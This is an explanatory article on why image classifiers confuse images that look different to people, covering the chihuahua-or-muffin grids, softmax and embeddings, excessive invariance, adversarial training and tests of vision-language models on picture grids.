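# Why image classifiers confuse things that look nothing alike to people, and what this shows about learned categories

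## What the sheepdog-or-mop pictures show and how a classifier compares images

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a score for each label in a fixed list, such as "mop" or "Chihuahua". Smithsonian magazine's *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition* puts these models' success rates near 90 percent, up from about 60 percent fifteen years earlier. The remaining errors include some that no person would make. The pictures people most often use to illustrate these errors began as a joke that didn't involve a computer.

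Karen Zack posted picture grids on Twitter as @teenybiscuit, each with a question. She posted "Sheepdog or mop?" on 9 March 2016 and "chihuahua or muffin?" a day later, according to dated posts collected by Boston 25 News. Her comparison of ducklings with plantains dates from November 2015. NPR's *Canine Or Cuisine?* traces the craze to her grid of labradoodles and fried chicken. Imitators soon made grids of pugs and loaves of bread, and of shar-peis and croissants.

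A grid holds 16 small photographs of two subjects, mixed together. Zack made one by saving pictures to her phone, shuffling the two subjects and posting a screenshot, according to Barnes in *Hilarious Twitter Ingeniously Pairs Pictures of Animals*. Barnes adds that the colours and textures get confusing at thumbnail size. Zack also chose pictures that matched. From a distance, a chihuahua's snout and eyes look much like the blueberries in a muffin, and *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) used this resemblance to build a test set for models. The tight framing also hides the difference in size, because a dog's face and a muffin fill about the same share of their cells.

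Small pictures are hard for people to recognise in any case. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, a methods paper, describes an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until more than half of the participants failed to name the object. The share of people who recognised the object fell abruptly, by about 71 percentage points on average, between the smallest recognisable crop and the next one down. In a study of simulated prosthetic vision, *Motion Parallax Improves Object Recognition in the Presence of Clutter*, 70 online participants had a median recognition rate of 100 percent at 480 by 480 pixels and 50 percent at 20 by 20. Background clutter lowered the 20-by-20 figure to 30 percent and then to 10. A thumbnail on a phone keeps far more detail than 20 by 20 pixels, so these results are a poor guide to how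 many people would fail on Zack's grids. They do show that people need enough pixels to recognise an object, and that a cluttered background makes recognition at low resolution even harder.

In the grids, images look alike to people but belong to different categories, so a classifier that confuses them makes a mistake a hurried person might also make. Models also treat images as the same when they look different to people. Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018) shows a landscape without sheep that Microsoft's commercial image-labelling service tagged as containing sheep. In 2017 a student group at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph by an imperceptible amount, and a Google classifier labelled it guacamole. These confusions, which people don't make, are the main puzzle. Zack's grids are their popular symbol, but a slightly misleading one, because people struggle with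 the grids too.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a table of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted combinations of its inputs and sends the results to the next. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the layers extract increasingly abstract features.

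The list of numbers that comes out just before the scoring step is the embedding. It is much shorter than the image. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, worked with embeddings of 768 numbers, one for every 196 in a 224 by 224 picture. A typical classifier then computes one raw score, the logit, for each label. It multiplies the embedding, entry by entry, by a list of weights belonging to that label, adds up the products and adds a constant:

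$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and the constant for label $k$. Training adjusts these weights and constants, along with the rest of the network, until the right label tends to get the highest score on the training images.

Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function rescales them to positive numbers that add up to 1:

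$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose a toy classifier with three labels is given a picture of something white and stringy, and its logits are 6 for mop, 4 for sheepdog and 0 for muffin. The exponentials of these logits are about 403.4, 54.6 and 1, which sum to about 459. Dividing each by the sum gives softmax confidences of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, so the classifier outputs "mop".

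Softmax confidence measures how high a label scores relative to the other labels on the list, so a confidence of 0.88 for mop does not by itself mean an 88 percent chance that the picture shows a mop. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of −5, −7 and −11 give exactly the same confidences as 6, 4 and 0, even though every score is 11 lower. Confidence also depends on how many labels are on the list. If the toy classifier had 998 other labels in place of muffin, each with a logit of 0, the confidence for mop would drop to about 0.28, even though the scores for mop and sheepdog stayed the same. Finding out how often the classifier is right when it reports 0.88 requires counting its correct answers at that confidence.

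Several kinds of network can turn pixels into an embedding. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so the same edge or bit of fur produces the same response wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas. AlexNet, a convolutional network, won a major recognition contest by a large margin in 2012. Vision transformers, which Smithsonian magazine describes as gradually replacing convolutional networks, cut the image into patches and update each patch's numbers using those of the other patches.

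Vision-language models learn from images and text together, either to match the two or to answer questions about images. CLIP and SigLIP match them by placing pictures and phrases in a shared embedding space. A user can turn either model into a classifier by listing phrases and choosing the one closest to the picture. Models that answer questions can process a whole grid of pictures at once, and *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) tested several of these models on naming all 16 cells of a chihuahua-and-muffin picture.

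### The fixed list of labels

The 2012 contest used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its best-known portion has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. The pictures came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid annotators checked that each matched its label. Much of the research on classifier errors uses models trained on these 1,000 labels, so it matters which labels were included.

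ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2* lists mops under "swab, swob, mop" and has two labels that could fit the sheepdog: "Old English sheepdog, bobtail", a shaggy breed, and "komondor", a Hungarian breed whose white coat hangs in cords. Boston 25 News called the dog in Zack's grid a Hungarian sheepdog, which points to the komondor. Chihuahua, bagel and guacamole also have labels, but muffin, labradoodle and fried chicken do not. The larger ImageNet database has 1,335 pictures of muffins, according to *Deep Learning Approach for Very Similar Objects Recognition* (2018), but a standard 1,000-label classifier cannot correctly label the muffins that make up half of the most famous grid.

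The classifier must also choose a label for every picture. The list has no "none of these" entry, and the confidences must add up to 1, so some label always ranks first. A photograph of a muffin has to be labeled bagel, dough, Chihuahua or one of the 997 others, and an X-ray or a screen of random static also gets a label from the list. The contest rules let entrants submit five ranked guesses per picture, all from the same list.

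An engineer can add a rule that discards any answer below some confidence, say 0.5. That helps only if unfamiliar pictures produce low confidences, which softmax cannot guarantee. In the example above, three low logits still yield 0.88 because of the gaps between them. With a matching model such as CLIP, the user can include "none of these" as one of the phrases, but the model will choose it only if that phrase's embedding is the closest to the picture's.

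Zack's question restricts people's answers in a similar way, but their task is much easier than the classifier's. Anyone who reads "sheepdog or mop?" knows that each cell holds one or the other, while the ImageNet classifier has to distinguish the komondor from 117 other kinds of dog as well as from the mop. The usual way of counting errors also treats all mistakes equally, so calling a komondor an Old English sheepdog counts the same as calling it a mop.

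*Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* notes that memorising 1,000 categories is intractable for human observers, so people could not take the same test as the classifiers. Several studies that compare people with models therefore use a reduced list of 16 categories, from airplane to truck. That list groups every breed under "dog" and has no category for mops.

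### Three measures of similarity

Whether two images are similar depends on what one compares. The most literal measure is pixel distance, which subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Identical images have a distance of 0, but otherwise the measure follows human vision poorly. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The distance between the two versions is the greatest possible for images of that size, yet a person would see the same stripes. A komondor and a mop photographed on the same pale floor may be close in pixel distance just because the floor fills most of both pictures.

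Cosine similarity compares the embeddings instead:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *UISearch* (2025) explains, in its account of why the measure is standard, that the embeddings' lengths have no effect. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Ideally, pictures of similar things have embeddings that point in similar directions. Even then, two embeddings that lie very close together can get different labels if they fall on either side of the boundary between "mop" and "komondor", and two that lie far apart may both be labelled "mop". So anyone who claims that a model treats two images as the same needs to specify whether they mean the same label, nearly the same confidence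 or nearly the same embedding.

People compare the other two measures against human judgement, which is the least consistent of the three. Born and colleagues observe that similarity has no single definition and that people's answers shift with context. In one of their examples, the choices are a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When these appear beside a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe as the odd one out. A model that isn't shown the deer picks the dog, which is sensible without that context because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles.

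People also mix how a thing looks with what it is when they judge similarity. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) used two large public collections of human similarity judgements and a third that records which pictures people confuse, and concluded that none of the three measures visual similarity alone. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that embeddings of written captions predicted people's image-similarity judgements better than features computed from the images did. A caption describes what is in a picture but includes almost nothing about how it looks. Many people who had just mistaken a chihuahua for a muffin would presumably still answer that the two are not at all similar.

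Born and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity matches human judgments, using a dataset in which participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. They converted these choices into odd-one-out problems with three images, where guessing would score 0.333. Unmodified embeddings from a vision transformer trained with labels, the closest model in the study to an ordinary classifier, scored 0.386. SigLIP scored 0.471, and DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, scored 0.536. These comparisons left out the central picture, which had guided the human choices. When the researchers added a component that used it, along with a learned adjustment of the embeddings, the scores rose to 0.539, 0.682 and 0.657 respectively. Missing context therefore explains part of the original shortfall. Some of the remaining shortfall may be noise, because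 only one person judged each trial.

*Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports that image embeddings from a CLIP model given further training agreed with human votes 71.1 percent of the time. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 volunteers which of two pairs was more similar. Image embeddings from CLIP and SigLIP models matched the majority choice in about 59 to 64 percent of image comparisons, where chance is 50 percent. The test had only 100 image comparisons, which leaves a margin of roughly ten percentage points either way, so the lower scores are hard to distinguish from chance. The volunteers also agreed little with each other. On the text and image questions that exactly two people had judged, their agreement was 0.056 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two people disagree, a model can match only one of them. The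 pairs came from randomly matched words, and many of the questions may have had no obvious answer.

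## Why a classifier must treat many different images alike

ResNet-50, a convolutional network that researchers often use as a baseline, turns the 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers and then into 1,000 logits. Each pixel value is one of 256 levels, or 8 bits, so there are $2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible images of this size. An embedding with 32 bits per number can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different values, so on average at least $2^{1{,}138{,}688}$ images must share each embedding. This calculation doesn't depend on the network's weights, so better training can change which images share an embedding but can't give every image its own.

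A classifier's purpose is to group images, so it has to give the same answer for a komondor seen from the left, from the right, in sunlight and in snow. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a change to an image a nuisance if a person would keep the label, and semantic if a person would choose a different one. A good classifier keeps its answer under nuisance changes and switches it under semantic ones. Excessive invariance means that the answer stays the same after a semantic change. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) makes much the same distinction between invariance that lets a model generalise and invariance that makes it overgeneralise.

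### Same label, same logits, same features

Jacobsen and colleagues define three sets of images that a network treats as the same as a given image $x$:

$$\{x^* : D(x^*) = D(x)\}, \qquad \{x^* : F(x^*) = F(x)\}, \qquad \{x^* : F_i(x^*) = F_i(x)\}$$

Here $D$ is the top-ranked label, $F$ is the full list of logits and $F_i$ is the list of activations at layer $i$. Sharing a label is the weakest condition. In the toy classifier for mops, sheepdogs and muffins, logits of (6, 4, 0) and (2, 1, 0) both give "mop", but with confidences of 0.88 and 0.67. Sharing all the logits is stronger because it fixes both the label and every confidence. Sharing the activations at an internal layer is stronger still, because every later layer then has identical inputs and produces identical outputs, including the logits.

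Two images can have the same logits even if their embeddings differ. ResNet-50's last step turns the embedding's 2,048 numbers into 1,000 logits, so the embedding can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. An engineer can separate images that share only their logits by training a new scoring step on the same embeddings, but no scoring step can separate images that share an embedding.

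A level set contains all the images to which a model gives the same score for one chosen label. Being in the same level set is a weaker condition than having the same logits, because two images can have the same score for mop and quite different scores for the other labels.

Excessive invariance occurs when a classifier gives the same label to two images that a person would label differently. It is the counterpart of the better-known adversarial perturbation, which changes the classifier's label but not a person's. One picture can be an example of both, depending on which image it is compared with. For example, a picture of a komondor that a classifier labels "mop" shows excessive invariance when compared with a photograph of a mop, but matches the adversarial case when compared with a correctly labelled photograph of the same dog.

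Even the strongest condition is easy to meet in some networks. Many use an operation called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so two inputs produce identical activations if they differ only in how negative they make some units' values. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They found a "3", a "6" and a "4" that produced exactly the same activations in the network's first layer of 100 units.

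Even a layer with far more units than the image has pixels can respond identically to different images. Behrmann and colleagues also trained a network with 3,500 units in its first layer, more than four for each of the 784 pixels. The result depended on how many units stayed above zero for a particular image. With 784 or more active units, the activations should identify the input uniquely. With fewer than about 723, the set of inputs that shared those activations was infinite in extent, assuming no limit on pixel values. Between those numbers, the set was infinite in extent for some images and finite for others, and where it was finite, the possible changes to the image were too small to see.

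### A komondor, a mop and some pale stripes

Suppose a classifier computes its score for "komondor" from three cues, each measured from 0 to 1:

$$s = 3 \times \text{cord texture} + 2 \times \text{paleness} + 0 \times \text{face}$$

A picture of a komondor dog measures 0.9 for cord texture, 0.8 for paleness and 1 for face. A mop and a square of pale striped noise each measure 0.9, 0.8 and 0. With weights of 3, 2 and 0, all three images score 2.7 + 1.6 = 4.3. The network may have detected the dog's face in an earlier layer, but the face has a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the score.

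Raising the face weight from 0 to 4 lifts the dog's score to 8.3. The mop and the noise stay at 4.3, because a weight can only separate images that differ in the cue it multiplies. To separate those two, the classifier would need another cue, such as one for a handle. The new weight also creates new groupings, since pale stripes with a dog's face pasted on them would now score 8.3.

Training sets these weights, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the confidence for the correct label, so it is near 0 when that confidence is near 1. Suppose the training pictures show only komondors and muffins, and that muffins always score 0. With weights of 3, 2 and 0, the confidence for the komondor is already $1/(1 + e^{-4.3})$, or about 0.987, and the loss is about 0.013. Adding a face weight of 4 would reduce the loss by only about 0.013, to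 about 0.0002.

The size of each training step shows the same thing. The slope of the loss with respect to the face weight is $-(1 - p)$ times the face cue. At the start of training, when all weights are 0 and the confidence is 0.5, the slope has a size of 0.5. Once the classifier is confident from cord texture and paleness, the size has fallen to about 0.013. Training still pushes the classifier to use the face, but nearly forty times more weakly, and the push keeps shrinking as the confidence grows.

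Mops in the training set would change this a great deal. A classifier that used only cord texture and paleness would have to give the dog and the mop the same confidences, at best 0.5 for each label, with a loss of about 0.69 per picture. Using the face would remove nearly all of that loss. ImageNet includes both labels, so training on it favors telling the two apart. It contains no pictures labelled as striped noise, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the classifier labels such noise. Only experiments can show which cues trained models use, but the arithmetic explains how a classifier can make few errors on its training data and still lack a cue that any person would use.

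### Running a network backwards

A real network uses too many cues to list, and ordinary layers discard information along the way, so it is hard to see what the final scores leave out. Jacobsen and colleagues got around this by building a network that discards nothing. Their "fully invertible RevNet" outputs as many numbers as it receives, and running it backwards from all the outputs recovers the image exactly. A small group of the outputs served as the logits, and the rest, which they call nuisance variables, played no part in the decision. For a 224 by 224 image and 1,000 labels, that would leave 149,528 unused numbers.

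The network misclassified 29.5 percent of ImageNet's validation images, which was similar to two ordinary networks, VGG19 (28.7 percent) and ResNet-18 (30.4 percent). Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture had exactly the same logits as the first image, so the network's confidence in each of the 1,000 labels was also the same. To a person, it looked like the second image, sometimes with coloured blotches. They could combine almost any content with almost any set of logits.

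The team got the same outcome with ResNet-152, an ordinary convolutional network, so the effect is not just a quirk of invertible networks. They adjusted an image's pixels over 3,000 steps until its logits matched those of another image, though only approximately this time.

The clearest evidence of what the logits left out came from the MNIST digits. A second classifier, trained only on the unused numbers, had an error rate of 0.34 percent, slightly below the logits' 0.39 percent. The network therefore still held nearly all the information needed to identify a digit in numbers that had no effect on its answer.

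A geometric task from the same work shows how this can happen without any test errors. Each point to classify lies on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. A correct rule would compute a point's distance from the centre using all 100 coordinates. A rule that uses only the first 99 can also reach perfect accuracy, because one coordinate rarely contributes much to the distance. But changing the hundredth coordinate alone can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, while the rule's answer stays the same.

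Jacobsen and colleagues describe the shortcoming of cross-entropy in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For their invertible network, the information that an image $x$ carries about its label $y$ splits into two parts:

$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s)$$

Here $z_s$ stands for the logits and $z_n$ for the unused numbers. Ordinary training raises $I(y; z_s)$. Once the logits determine the labels of the training images, the second term is 0 and no further gain is possible, however much information about the label the unused numbers also contain.

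Their remedy adds a second classifier, trained to read the label from the unused numbers, while the main network is trained both to get the label right and to make the second classifier fail. This forces information about the label into the logits. On MNIST, the main network's error rate hardly changed, at 0.38 percent, while the second classifier's rose from 0.34 to 27.7 percent. Guessing among ten digits would give an error of about 90 percent, so the unused numbers still held some information about the label. Swapping them between images now changed the style of the digits but left each digit recognisable.

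The researchers also added a shortcut to the training data. Each training image had one extra pixel whose position indicated the digit, and the test images had no such pixel. In a second version, each digit had its own type of background texture in the training images, and the test images had random textures.

| Test error after the shortcut fails | Extra pixel | Background texture |
|---|---|---|
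| ResNet, ordinary training | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary training | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new objective | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of up to about 38 percentage points over the ResNet, the weakest baseline. On the same invertible network, the new objective improves results by 22 points with the pixel and 14 with the textures. The gains are useful, but an error rate of 60 percent on handwritten digits is still very high, and the researchers tested the new objective only on variants of MNIST.

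### Directions that leave a score unchanged

The same effect appears in any differentiable classifier when one makes small changes to an image. Let $g(x)$ be the score for one label. Its gradient, $\nabla g(x)$, lists how quickly the score changes with each pixel value. Calculus gives the effect of a small step of length $\varepsilon$ in a direction $v$:

$$g(x + \varepsilon v) = g(x) + \varepsilon\, \nabla g(x) \cdot v + \text{terms of order } \varepsilon^2$$

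If $v$ is at right angles to the gradient, then $\nabla g(x) \cdot v = 0$, so changing the image slightly in the direction $v$ leaves the score the same to first order. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* by starting from a level set, the set of all inputs with the same score. The score is constant along any smooth path $\gamma(t)$ inside the set, so its derivative along the path, which is $\nabla g \cdot \gamma'(t)$ by the chain rule, is 0. The path therefore always runs at right angles to the gradient.

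This holds exactly for the komondor score, because the score is linear. Its gradient is (3, 2, 0). The direction (0, 0, 1), which changes only the face, is at right angles to the gradient, and so is (2, −3, 0). A picture with slightly more cord texture (1.0 instead of 0.9) and less paleness (0.65 instead of 0.8) still scores 3 + 1.3 = 4.3. Two images can therefore score the same because they differ only in a cue with a weight of 0, or because a gain in one cue cancels a loss in another.

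For an image of 150,528 numbers, a given score has one gradient direction and 150,527 independent directions at right angles to it, which leave the score unchanged to first order. At least 149,528 independent directions leave all 1,000 logits unchanged to first order, and at least 148,480 do the same for ResNet-50's whole embedding. Adversarial perturbations mostly follow the gradient, where a small change affects the score most. When the function is curved, moving along one of the other directions keeps the score nearly constant only for a short distance. To travel far along a level set, researchers correct their course at every step, as Balasubramanian and colleagues do in their search method.

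First-order flatness is a yes-or-no property, and in a real network most directions have some effect, large or small. Singular values measure how large. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of all the rates at which the embedding's numbers change with the pixels, so a small change $\Delta x$ in the image moves the embedding by about $J \Delta x$. Mathematicians can factor any such table as

$$J = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

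The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in pixel space, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, one for each direction. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ along the $i$-th direction moves the embedding by about $\varepsilon \sigma_i$. Suppose a map has singular values of 10 and 0.1 in two directions. A barely visible step of 0.1 in the first direction moves the embedding by 1, while an obvious step of 5 in the second moves it by only 0.5. The same map can therefore be too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others.

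Salman and colleagues computed these values for the image encoder of ImageBind, a model that maps pictures, text and other kinds of data into a shared embedding space. Its embedding has 1,024 numbers, so the Jacobian is a 1,024 by 150,528 table. A few directions affected the embedding far more than the rest. The embedding changed about ten thousand times faster along the directions their search for matching embeddings followed than along directions in the null space, where the Jacobian predicts no change.

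Small singular values also explain why an invertible network offers only limited protection. Such a network never merges two images exactly before its final step, but Behrmann and colleagues point out that it can shrink the difference between two very different images until almost nothing is left, which in practice has the same effect.

A small singular value is harmless where people are insensitive too. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks and people are insensitive to the same changes. For six photographs and several layers of the network VGG16, they computed the distortion that changed the layer's activations most and the one that changed them least. These two distortions are eigenvectors of $J^{\top} J$, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. Ten people then saw each photograph with and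 without a distortion, for one second each, and picked the more distorted version. The researchers varied the strength of the distortion until a person was right 75 percent of the time.

If a layer matched human vision, a distortion that hardly changed its activations would have to be much stronger for people to notice it than one that changed them a lot. The early layers of VGG16 came closer to this than the deeper ones, and the distortions that affected a layer least were generally easier for people to see the deeper the layer was. Berardino and colleagues suggest that the network had learned too much invariance, or that its architecture imposed it, since its deepest layers have fewer outputs than the image has pixels. Simple models of early human vision predicted the participants' thresholds better than any combination of VGG16's layers. This is direct evidence that the network's sensitivity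 to distortions differs from people's, but it comes from one network, few photographs and few observers.

Training itself seems to concentrate a network's sensitivity. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, summarised the singular values of 26 image encoders with an effective rank:

$$\frac{(\sum_i \sigma_i)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The rank equals 1 if a single direction accounts for all the sensitivity, and it equals the number of directions if all of them matter equally. On noise images, the average rank was 30.9 for networks with random weights and 18.4 after training, and the rank fell in all 26 networks. Chung and Kim estimated these ranks from a limited set of random probe directions, so the figures are useful for comparing networks but not for counting how many of the 150,528 directions matter. On natural images, ConvNeXt-Large, a network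 trained with labels, had the lowest rank, at 14.1. According to their analysis of the loss, classification training shapes the Jacobian, to first order, only along directions that help to separate the labels, which agrees with the komondor arithmetic.

The same work includes a test in which an encoder had to match pictures of simple coloured shapes by where each shape stood. DINOv2 and MAE, another encoder trained without labels, often gave cosine similarities above 0.97 both to the picture with the right arrangement and to pictures with the wrong one. A person can immediately tell a circle to the left of a square from a square to the left of a circle.

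### When protection against small changes goes too far

Adversarial perturbations exploit the directions in which the network is sensitive, so an obvious defence is to make it less sensitive. Adversarial training does this by computing a harmful perturbation for each training image and training the network to give the perturbed image its original label. The engineer has to choose how large a perturbation to defend against, and so assumes that smaller changes never alter what the image shows.

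*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows why there is no single right size of change for a network to resist. For a given image, consider the smallest change that would lead people to choose a different label. If the network resists only changes up to that size, some larger but meaningless change may still fool it. If it resists larger changes too, it must give the old label to an image that people would now label differently.

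Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which gave a pixel distance of 19 from the original. They also spread random noise of the same total size over the original photograph, and the noise was invisible. A classifier that ignored every change of that size would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch. A distance measure that always agreed with people would avoid this error, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

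The researchers tested the argument on MNIST. For each digit, their program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used that image to calculate a small change that might turn one digit into the other. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a "3" into a "5". Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. When the program could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 of 100 images. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and this worked for 88 percent of them.

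An undefended network agreed with the new human label on 51 percent of the altered digits that people now read differently, while five defended networks agreed on between 8 and 27 percent. Agreement fell as the size of the perturbations used in training grew. Even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended one.

One network's designers had proved that it would keep the correct label for at least 87 percent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was sound, and the network kept the original label on 96 percent of the program's 100 altered digits. But people no longer agreed with many of those labels, and the network matched people's labels only about 60 percent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched them 12 percent of the time, which is about as good as guessing.

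A network this rigid can still do well on ordinary test digits because the data contain cues that are very stable but only loosely tied to what a digit is. One example is the number of bright pixels, which small changes to the pixels do not affect. This number would be little help in recognising an 8 among handwritten digits in general, but it is fairly predictive in MNIST, where all the digits are centred and straightened. Rotating and shifting the training images made the defended networks' labels match people's more often, though still less often than the undefended network's labels did.

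The trade-off may be less rigid than these experiments suggest. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a convolutional network trained on both kinds of example at once was relatively robust to both kinds of failure. Training on one kind and then the other worked less well. The method is expensive because the program that generated the new examples often got the label wrong, so people had to label them.

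Adversarial training may have the opposite effect on a network's internal features. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to construct images that look different to people but produce nearly the same features in a robust network. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people found it easier to recognise images that a robust ResNet-50 treated as unchanged than the corresponding images for a standard ResNet-50, although the gap narrowed when the researchers used deeper layers. A network can still give two images the same label when its features distinguish them. Robust training can therefore bring a network's features closer to human vision while making its labels too insensitive to small changes that matter.

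### Photographs among all possible images

The count at the start of this section covers every possible arrangement of pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. People would not give static any label, so two squares of static that share an embedding are not a case of excessive invariance. Photographs are a minute fraction of the total. Even a quadrillion photographs ($10^{15}$) could each have a different embedding, because a ResNet-50 embedding with 32 bits per number can take about $10^{19{,}728}$ different values. Many of those photographs must share a label, since there are only 1,000 labels, but labels are meant to group images.

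The gradient argument has a similar limit. It guarantees a huge number of directions in which a small step barely changes the score, but most of these steps add only faint noise, and a person would still see the same komondor. Jacobsen and colleagues did produce recognisable pictures with identical logits, but they computed them deliberately. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might never contain their altered digits, because its makers centred and straightened every image.

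Good results on a test set cannot rule out such collisions. Salman and colleagues note that even the largest dataset covers the space of possible images very sparsely. The rule that used 99 of 100 coordinates also had a perfect score. The mathematics proves that a classifier treats some very different images alike, but it doesn't estimate how often two of them will be ordinary photographs.

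## Mistakes on ordinary photographs

Errors on real photographs can provide the estimate that the mathematics doesn't. The picture grids are a natural place to start because so many people have tried them on models. But sixteen pictures chosen because they look alike can't give an error rate for photographs in general. To measure that, researchers have had to run models on thousands of ordinary photographs.

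### The grid cut into single pictures

Mariya Yao cut the chihuahua-and-muffin grid into its 16 pictures and sent them one at a time to six commercial image-recognition services. Google's service ranked "muffin" first for six of the seven muffins she counted. For the seventh, it returned "snout" and "dog breed group". The other five services never ranked "muffin" first for any muffin, and their labels included "bread", "cookie" and "cupcake". Microsoft's service also wrote captions, three of which described a muffin as a stuffed animal or teddy bear.

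A service with no muffin label can hardly do better than "bread", which is at least a baked good. "Snout" and "teddy bear" are much worse, because they label food as an animal or a toy. Most services avoided such errors. For one muffin that Yao discusses in detail, every service except Microsoft's recognised food, and for one chihuahua all six recognised a dog, though a few missed the breed.

Yao did not test her joking claim that a toddler would beat the machines. One of her six services, Cloudsight, combined software with human workers, so its captions are poor evidence about software. Her muffin count may also be off by one, because *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* lists eight muffins among the same 16 image files. If that is right, Google's score would be six or seven out of eight.

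### The whole grid at once

A vision-language model given the whole grid must track the cells as well as recognise what is in them. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested several models on two grids, one of chihuahuas and muffins and one of dogs and fried chicken. The models had to name the content of every cell by row and column. The paper reports that GPT-4 named all 16 cells correctly in both grids and Gemini Pro named about half. The open models did far worse, and one listed 17 cells in a single row and called every one "Dogs".

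Scored against GPT-4's answers, Gemini got 12 of 16 cells right in the muffin grid and 8 of 16 in the chicken grid, and its errors filled whole rows. In the chicken grid, it answered "dog, chicken, dog, chicken" for all four rows, which matches the top two rows but is wrong for every cell in the bottom two. A model that had trouble telling dogs from chicken would probably make more scattered errors, so Gemini may have continued a pattern instead of classifying each cell separately.

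GPT-4's perfect score is less impressive for the same reason. In its answers, muffins and chihuahuas alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so a model could have filled in all 16 cells after recognising one. The picture could also have been in GPT-4's training data. Quantum Bit, a technology outlet, reported that GPT-4 solved the famous grid but failed when Xin Eric Wang of the University of California, Santa Cruz, rearranged the same pictures. GPT-4 then miscounted them and misidentified chihuahuas it had previously got right.

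Wang guessed that GPT-4 had memorised the answer to the original grid, and in a reply to another user, GPT-4 did call the grid a visual pun or famous meme. But rearranging the pictures would also break up a checkerboard, so his test can't show whether GPT-4 relied on memory or followed the pattern. A user who sent five of the pictures separately got correct answers for all five. This evidence comes from a few conversations that people posted online, and the explanations needed a controlled test.

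### Recognising a picture and finding its cell

In *Muffin or Chihuahua?* (2024), Fan, Gu and colleagues wrote three questions about each image in a large set, where every image combined several pictures. Some of these images were real posters and web screenshots. The researchers made the rest by placing two to eight pictures on a blank canvas. Despite the title, most of the pictures showed neither muffins nor dogs.

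Before assembling the combined images, the researchers showed each picture to the models on its own and kept only those that every model interpreted correctly. A wrong answer about a combined image was therefore unlikely to mean that the model couldn't recognise the picture itself. The three questions were whether any or all of the pictures contained a given thing, what the picture at a given position showed, and which position held a described picture.

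| Correct answers on assembled images | GPT-4o | Gemini Pro Vision | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do any or all pictures contain it? | 94.3% | 81.0% | 96.8% | 47.2% |
| What does the picture at this position show? | 83.0% | 72.5% | 97.1% | 43.5% |
| Which position holds this picture? | 49.0% | 63.2% | 94.0% | 24.4% |

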